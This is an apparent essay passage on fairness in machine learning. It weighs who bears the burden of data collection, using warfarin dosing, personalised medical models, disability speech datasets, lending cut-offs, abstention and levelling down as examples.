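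Other rules besides Nash bargaining are defensible. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares several, including one that gives every group the same absolute gain. In this example, that rule would reduce each group's burden by 1.19, and the total burden would be 4.48, slightly higher than under Nash bargaining. Group A has the worse treatments to begin with, so someone who wants to favour disadvantaged people would probably prefer equal gains, or a rule that helps Group A even more.

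Baek and Farias also applied their method to records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can be dangerous. They calculated the losses to three racial groups if a system learned the right doses by trial and error. Minimizing the total loss gave the groups gains of 7.6, 23.7 and 69.2 over learning alone. Nash bargaining changed these gains to 24.6, 25.6 and 49.4. The worst-off group's gain more than tripled, while the total gain fell by less than 1%.

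Fairness reduced the total gain more when the patients were grouped by age. The total fell by 6.1%, while the gain for patients under 70 rose by 17.6%. All these figures come from a model of the records, and no patient received warfarin in this way. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume that sharing the burden of exploration will greatly reduce the total gain.

A fair division doesn't make the experiment acceptable. In the warfarin calculation, one group gives up more than a quarter of its gain so that another can gain more, and its members might reasonably want a say in that. Patients in a clinical trial have agreed to take part, but someone who follows directions from an app usually doesn't know that it may be using her to test a road.

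### When answering makes the service worse

People who tell a system about themselves usually expect better results in return. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that they may get worse ones. The researchers propose two conditions for the fair use of facts such as sex, age group or HIV status:

- Every group gets predictions at least as accurate as it would from a generic model that doesn't ask for these facts.
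- No group would get more accurate predictions by claiming to be another group.

A developer can check both conditions by training one extra model. If either fails, some people would do better to lie or leave the question blank, so it is hard to see why they should answer it truthfully.

In an invented example from the paper, a disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 old women in a sample, but none of the 24 young women or 27 old men. A generic model that uses neither age nor sex predicts that nobody has the disease, and makes 50 mistakes. A simple personalised model adds something to the risk score for being young and something for being female. To identify the young men and the old women, each addition must be large enough on its own to produce a positive prediction. Young women get both additions, so the model predicts the disease for all of them. It makes 24 mistakes, but all of them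 are about young women, a group for which the generic model made none.

Something similar happened with real data on sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Asking for age and sex reduced the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30, the error fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These are errors on the training data, though Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects in new patients.

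In four of the six medical datasets they tested, the type of model that medical researchers use most often gave at least one group significantly less accurate predictions than the conditions allow. In a further study of 2,066 patients with kidney injury, asking for sex and race reduced the overall error in predicting deaths by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. Men whose recorded race was neither Black nor white would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. The test sample had about 400 patients across six groups, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

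The simplest remedy is to give the generic model's predictions to any group that the personalised model serves worse, and to stop asking its members the question. Building a separate model for each group sometimes works better, but it can fail when a group is small. In one dataset, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10 points.

A hospital may still need to know patients' race to check whether its model works equally well for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the hospital should then tell patients that it will use their answers to check the model, not to make predictions about them. This is a different exchange, since a patient who answers may not benefit herself.

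The two conditions are a minimum. They compare averages for whole groups, so some members can lose even when their group gains. They also leave out the burden of answering. A question about sexual history that improves accuracy by 0.1 points would meet both conditions, though many patients would think the gain too small to justify answering it.

### Who gets paid and who controls the data

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign records speech that software often fails to recognize, including that of people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Participants record themselves at home and can earn up to $180, and caregivers who help them can earn up to $90. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund the project. The five competitors get recordings from a single collection, so participants largely avoid repeated requests.

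About 2,000 people had taken part by the end of September 2025, according to the Speech Accessibility Project. State privacy laws have kept it from recruiting in Texas, Washington and Illinois, the home state of the university that runs it, so people with the same disabilities there can't contribute.

Participants have good reason to think that their recordings help people like them. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reports that before it began, the largest collection of speech affected by disability covered 16 people with cerebral palsy. The project's recordings have since made Microsoft's speech recognition software 18% to 60% more accurate, depending on the speaker's disability. The project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports that, in an earlier study, a model trained on speakers with Parkinson's was 30% more accurate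 on similar recordings than one that wasn't.

How much a participant gains depends on whose software she uses. Zoom says that in its own test on the project's recordings, its software got 5.72% of words wrong, while the worst competitor, a model from OpenAI, got 21.68% wrong. Zoom chose the test and has an interest in the result, but the recordings are shared, so others can repeat the comparison.

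The participants don't control what happens to the data. The university stores it and, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*, sends it without names to the sponsors and to other organisations that sign an agreement. Someone who dislikes one of the five sponsors can stay out of the project, but she can't give her recordings to only the other four.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is meant for finding failures in systems rather than training better ones. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes it as the first public, demographically balanced test of its kind with proper consent, licensing and payment. It has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Unlike the people pictured in Diversity in Faces, these participants could choose whether to be included, and Scimex's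 *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that Sony told them about the risks before they agreed.

But a test helps the people in it only if developers run it and then fix what they find. FHIBE also averages about 25 people per country or region, far too few to show how well a system works for a minority within one of them. Nature Asia's *人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して* (2025) notes that making even this dataset was difficult and expensive, so smaller developers may not be able to follow Sony's example.

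Other projects give a community more control. Howard University, a historically Black university, worked with Google to record about 600 hours of African American English. Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may use them, although Google can use them in its own products. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media held a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of the Māori language in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. Te Hiku Media licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori, and has refused to sell the recordings to outside companies.

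Community ownership addresses the organiser's complaint that academics took the credit and the grants, because outsiders have to negotiate with an institution that can refuse. But a Māori speaker whose phone comes from a company without access to the recordings may get worse service, and that company may ask Māori speakers for new ones. The institution also doesn't necessarily speak for everyone whose data it holds, so individual contributors still need to know what they are agreeing to.

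### The work of not being asked

Members of small groups also carry a burden when they are left alone, because they then spend their time correcting the system's mistakes. Like answering questions, this work is unpaid, so leaving them alone may not be the kinder choice.

Given the 8-point error gap between ChicanX and Caucasian American speakers, a ChicanX speaker who dictates 500 words a day would have 40 extra mistakes to correct. At three seconds each, correcting them would take two minutes a day, or about 12 hours a year. Together, 10,000 such speakers would lose about 120,000 hours a year.

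Recording 1,000 members of the group for three hours each would take 3,000 hours. If the recordings removed only a tenth of the extra mistakes, the group would save about 12,000 hours a year and make up the time in three months. On these figures, the group would lose more time if a developer tried to spare it by not asking.

The person who makes the recordings gains less from this than her group does. She gives up three hours and saves a little over one hour a year, while nine members in ten save the same amount without doing anything. These members are free riders in Jung and colleagues' sense, though they are hardly to blame. This imbalance is a good reason for the developer to pay her, even if she would have volunteered, and the developer is better placed to pay than the other members of her group.

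The calculation also depends on developers sharing the recordings. If 20 developers each made their own, and each person used only one developer's product, the group would spend 60,000 hours to save the same 12,000 a year. It would take five years to make up the time, and the developers might well be asking for more recordings by then.

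## Whether a system can act fairly without knowing more

Small groups bear most of the burden when developers collect more data, so it would help if a system could treat their members fairly without learning more about them. For example, a bank could accept lower scores from applicants it knows little about, or hand their applications to a loan officer. If these alternatives work, there is much less reason to think that fairness requires more data.

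Reich compares the most familiar substitute, affirmative action, with what she calls affirmative information. Affirmative action lowers the standard for members of a disadvantaged group, while affirmative information keeps the same standard and gathers more data about them, so that more of the qualified members meet it.

### What equal chances require

Suppose two groups differ in their average outcomes, and that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in either group. Reich proves that, as long as the lender makes some mistakes, qualified people in the lower-average group can have at least as good a chance as those in the other group only if one of these things is true:

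- The lower-average group makes up a larger share of the people who get loans than of the people who would repay them.
- The lender's predictions are more accurate for the lower-average group. Its rejections must be right more often than in the other group, and its acceptances at least as often.

In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In one group 80 would repay, and in the other 60 would. At first the lender is equally reliable about both groups. In each group, 90% of the people it accepts repay, and 60% of the people it rejects would have defaulted.

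| | Accepted | Repay | Default | Chance of a loan for someone who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-average group | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Lower-average group, equally reliable predictions | 40 | 36 | 4 | 60% |
| Lower-average group, affirmative action | 85 | 54 | 31 | 90% |
| Lower-average group, affirmative information | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |

In the third row, the lender picks 45 more people at random from those it had rejected. This gives qualified applicants the chance they were missing, but the lender makes 31 bad loans instead of 4. In the last row, it knows enough to find the same 54 people with only 6 bad loans.

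Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal chances. To give both groups equal chances without affirmative action, a lender has to know the lower-average group better than the other, not just equally well. But the theorem applies only to groups with lower averages, and a poorly known group may not have a lower average. For example, bankers who have just moved abroad probably repay their loans more often than most people.

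Information can't remove every difference between the groups, either. In the last row, 15% of the lower-average group's defaulters get loans, compared with 40% in the higher-average group. Reich proves that if defaulters in the lower-average group must also have at least as good a chance of a loan as those in the other group, the lower-average group has to be over-represented. She suggests that the difference between defaulters' chances often doesn't matter, and it is hard to see why anyone should have an equal chance of a loan they won't repay.

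### How uncertainty pulls scores down

In Reich's model, a lender's score is its best estimate of an applicant's ability to repay. Among people in the same group with the same true ability, the average score is:

expected score = s × true ability + (1 − s) × group average

Here s is the share of within-group variation in ability that the scores capture. The formula resembles Phelps's, but the employer in his model uses the group average deliberately. Reich's lender doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because facts such as income and debt already reflect the difference between the groups. Deleting ethnicity or education from the file therefore doesn't remove the effect.

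In an invented example, the group averages are 60 and 40, and the scores capture half the variation in ability in each group. Two people, one from each group, both have a true ability of 70. Their expected scores are 65 and 55. For the second person's expected score to reach 65, the scores for her group would have to capture about 83% of the variation, while those for the other group still captured half.

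This would leave some members of her group worse off. The expected score of someone with an ability of 30 would fall from 35 to about 32, because the lender would no longer mistake him for a more typical member of the group. As in Phelps's model, he can lose a loan this way if the cut-off is low.

*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) points out that a group may have reason to hide information about its members so that more of them are selected. For example, if a lender accepts anyone with a score above 35 and knows only that a group's average score is 40, it accepts every member of the group.

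### A test on household bills

Reich tested both policies on a US census survey. The task was to predict whether people would report paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016, using answers they had given two years earlier. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of the others. Among people who would pay, a score based only on assets, debts and monthly income gave the less educated a lower chance of acceptance at every cut-off.

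For affirmative action, she lowered the cut-off for the less-educated group until people who would pay had the same chance of meeting it in both groups. For affirmative information, she kept the original cut-off but calculated new scores for the less-educated group using much more of the survey, including questions about food security, family structure and the use of social programmes. The average squared error for that group fell from 0.098 to 0.092.

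That is a small improvement on a very weak score. Giving every less-educated person an 89% chance of paying would also produce an error of about 0.098, so the original three facts were almost no help in predicting who would pay.

Even so, people accepted under affirmative information, which used the extra data, paid more often at every cut-off than those accepted under affirmative action. At many cut-offs, less-educated people who would pay also had a better chance under affirmative information than under the original score, although affirmative action initially helped them more.

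The comparison changed when Reich let the lender respond by choosing new cut-offs to maximise its profit. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter with the better-educated group, and the two groups' chances became equal at a level between their original ones. Affirmative information left the better-educated group's chances about the same and raised the other group's chances above their level under affirmative action, except where a default cost the lender relatively little. When a default cost about 45 times what a good loan earned, affirmative action made lending unprofitable.

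The exception could matter in practice. The bank described earlier loses $400 on a default and gains $100 on a good loan, so it lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. This cut-off is well below the average in both of Reich's groups, and she warns that affirmative information may work less well when the cut-off is so low.

The test also leaves out most of the burden of collecting the extra data. The people in the survey had already answered the questions, but a real lender would have to ask them, and would ask only the less-educated group. Wolff and Anderson would probably object to singling out people who didn't go to college and asking them whether they have enough to eat.

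### Different cut-offs for different groups

In theory, affirmative action can work well without the lender learning anything more about anyone. In the example with averages of 60 and 40, members of the lower-average group score 10 points less than equally able members of the other group. If ability varies equally within both groups, lowering the cut-off for the lower-average group by 10 points gives each member the same chance as an equally able person in the other group. The person with an ability of 30 then gains instead of losing. The lender is worse off, because people who just clear the lower cut-off are less able on average than those who just clear the higher one.

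This works so well only because the scores are equally informative about both groups. Suppose they capture a quarter of the variation in the lower-average group. Someone with an ability of 70 then has an expected score of 47.5, and someone with an ability of 30 has one of 37.5. A lower cut-off helps both of them, but the lender still can't reliably tell them apart. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) similarly concludes that affirmative action makes a university's student body more diverse, but that the university still can't identify the most skilled students as well in the group it knows less about.

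In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) calculated what such policies would cost a lender, using about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that lending was profitable when the chance of avoiding default was above 82%, and compared each policy with the most profitable set of separate cut-offs for four racial groups:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
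|---|---|
| The same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity: people who wouldn't default have the same chance in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds: people who would default also have the same chance in every group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity: the same share of every group gets loans | 69.8% |

Demographic parity is the most expensive of these policies and the easiest to satisfy with poor decisions. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. They add that this can easily happen when the lender has little data on one of the groups.

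Their argument for equal opportunity is partly about incentives. Ordinarily, a lender that can't identify the good borrowers in a small group rejects them. Under equal opportunity it has to lend to them and absorb the extra defaults, which gives it a reason to pay for better data. Equalised odds gives a stronger incentive, because the lender must predict as badly for everyone as it does for the group it predicts worst. If this costs the lender $1 per customer across a million customers, better data on a group of 1,000 could be worth up to $1 million. This incentive would solve the economical view's problem with small groups, but the million customers get worse decisions until the lender collects the data.

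On this argument, lower cut-offs are a way to make the lender learn more. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a finished model only when better data can no longer be obtained.

Setting the cut-offs also takes data. A lender has to know how often people with each score in each group repaid, and if it has seen only 20 good borrowers from a group, each one shifts its estimate of their chances by 5 percentage points. Different cut-offs may also be illegal. *Dropping Standardized Testing* notes that US law on affirmative action has been restrictive since a 2023 Supreme Court decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which Reich wrote with Suhas Vijaykumar, proves that a single cut-off can sometimes produce equal error rates if the developer constructs the scores for that purpose.

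The profit figures assume that the lender is predicting the right thing. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that developers measure accuracy against a proxy for what matters, so an adjustment that appears to reduce accuracy may improve it. For example, the hospital that used past spending to measure need understated the need of everyone in one group by 3 units. Adding 3 to each of their scores would correct this without learning anything more about any patient. But somebody would first have to examine enough of these patients to discover the error, and the correction works only because the error is the same for everyone in the group.

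### Evening out errors by chance

If a lender has no new facts to improve its predictions for one group, it sometimes has to make its predictions worse for another group to equalize error between them.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, analyse a method that does it while keeping the scores calibrated. For some randomly selected people in the better-predicted group, the system withholds its real prediction and reports the group's average instead. Suppose the cost of errors is 0.30 for one group and 0.20 for the other, and would be 0.40 for the second group if everyone in it received the average. The share of people whose predictions the system has to withhold is:

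(0.30 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.5

Half the people in the better-predicted group, chosen at random, lose their real prediction, and nobody in the other group gains anything. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method can do better if the scores must stay calibrated and the developer can't improve the original predictions. They call the result unsettling because most practitioners would object to random decisions in health care or criminal justice.

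The correction is sometimes impossible. Equalising false positives between Black and white defendants on COMPAS would have required predictions worse than giving everyone in a group its average risk. "On Fairness and Calibration" concludes that the most meaningful change in that case would be to collect more data or more useful facts. On a small heart-disease dataset, the two age groups already had similar weighted error rates, so the correction did little harm.

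*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) adds that random corrections are unfair within the group, because they take predictions away from people at random rather than from those about whom the system is least certain.

Their alternative is to collect more facts about people who are hard to classify and fewer about the rest, keeping the average per person the same. They tested this on several datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify poor families. With the same total number of facts, both groups had fewer errors than under random correction.

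This method spares many people from unnecessary questions. If 80% of applicants need 4 questions and 20% need 14, the average is only 6. But people who are hard to classify still have to answer more questions, and the method counts a question about income the same as one about a therapist. The developer also needs complete records for the people in the training data, so it can't start by asking everyone fewer questions.

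### Passing the case to a human

A system that has little information about someone could decline to judge them and let a human decide, which researchers call abstention. This depends on the system detecting when it is likely to be wrong.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, used five datasets to test what happens when models answer only the cases they are most confident about. On one dataset, models judged whether one sentence followed from another. When a model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. Both groups improved, but the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

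When a model was used to identify hair colour in photographs, its accuracy for the worst-served group fell as it abstained more often. The model was most confident about that group when it was wrong. A similar problem can arise with chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

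Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the model to perform similarly well on all of them. This training required knowing which group each training example belonged to. Abstention therefore works best when the developer has already collected much of the information about groups that abstention was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a way to adjust almost any scoring model so that it abstains without creating unfair differences between groups. The method needs enough records from the people the model will score, but not their outcomes, so a lender could use applications from people it had rejected. The accuracy of the answers still depends on the quality of the original model.

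What happens after the system abstains matters just as much. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider a lender that withholds a prediction when its entropy is too high. Entropy measures uncertainty from 0, when the model is sure, to 1, when it thinks both outcomes are equally likely:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance of repayment. With a limit of 0.8, everyone whose chance is between about 24% and 76% goes to a loan officer. People from groups that the lender has little data about will often be among them. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. The officer can't see the future any better than the model can.

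Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be illegal discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow, since this keeps useful information and is easier to justify legally. They are unsure whether the flags would improve decisions, because people often misunderstand warnings about uncertainty or trust the software too much.

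A loan officer can help by phoning the applicant or reading her rent receipts, which the model can't do, but these are ways for the bank to learn more about her.

### Knowing less about everyone else

A system could also treat people more equally by ignoring some of what it knows about those it knows well. The usual reply is the levelling-down objection from philosophy, which holds that a more equal outcome isn't an improvement if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

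Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the example of software that predicts lung cancer in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Suppose the software identifies 90% of the white patients who will develop the disease and 70% of the Black patients who will. By treating more borderline cases as high risk, the hospital raises the figure for Black patients to 80%, but any further increase would cause too many false alarms. The hospital could then make the figures equal by telling some white patients who need follow-up care that they are at low risk. More white patients would go undiagnosed, with no benefit to Black patients.

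Mittelstadt and colleagues show that common fairness software produces this pattern because it searches for the most accurate model with a small enough gap between groups. Changing borderline decisions in both groups usually closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, but it helps one group and harms the other. A developer who sees only the size of the gap won't notice the harm.

Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities so that the audience would better match the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the fairness measures in the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

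The objection is weaker when people compete for something scarce. In the earlier example, two workers with the same test score of 80 received estimates of 76 and 68 because the employer knew one of them better. If the employer ignored enough of what it knew about that worker, both would get 68. With one job to fill, the lesser-known worker would gain an even chance instead of having none, although the employer would make a worse choice on average. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage in a competition, but not in cancer screening, where one patient's accurate diagnosis takes nothing from another.

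They also accept it as temporary pressure. A developer could refuse to release its best model until the model works acceptably for everyone, which would give customers a reason to demand better data.

Some researchers recommend a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a related rule that aims for equal benefits but sets a baseline for each group, which prevents levelling down, or making results worse for one group just to match another. Rules like these often leave a gap in accuracy between groups. Without new data, a hospital can also sometimes meet a minimum only by sending many healthy people for scans. Someone who rejects levelling down but still wants equal accuracy therefore has to favour learning more wherever that would help.

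### Systems that work for the person using them

Many of these substitutes make sense only when a system judges people. A trip planner doesn't allocate loans, and making its plans worse for typical travellers wouldn't help one who likes tram depots. Unlike a loan applicant, though, that traveller can tell the system what to assume about him.

Suppose 5 of 100 travellers have minority tastes. As in the earlier example, the average utility is 9.5 if the assistant asks nobody and 9 if it asks everybody. If it instead offers a setting that takes as much effort to change as answering two questions, and all five use it, the average is 9.9 and typical travellers don't have to do anything.

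But if only two of the five find the setting, the other three still get nothing they want. A profile helps people who know it exists and can describe their wishes in advance, which many can't. Correcting a profile may be easier than writing one. If an assistant shows a traveller that it has assumed he likes cathedrals, he can delete the assumption without having to explain his interest in trams.

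Letting people write their own profiles also suits the argument from respect, because they decide what to reveal. The system gets new information without any inquiry into their lives. A bank can't rely on such profiles in the same way, since an applicant has an obvious reason to describe herself as a good risk. She should be able to correct a record that lists a repaid debt as unpaid, but the bank will want proof.

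For the traveller who never opens the settings, the assistant can offer a mixed plan with something for several tastes. Speech recognisers can't hedge like this, because a transcript needs one word in each place. They can ask the speaker to repeat a word, but people with unusual accents would have to do this more often. If a recogniser asks about half the words it would get wrong, someone with a 24% error rate gets 12 requests in 100 words, while someone with a 12% error rate gets 6. The speaker with the unusual accent needs the developer to record more people who sound like her, unless she has a human typist.
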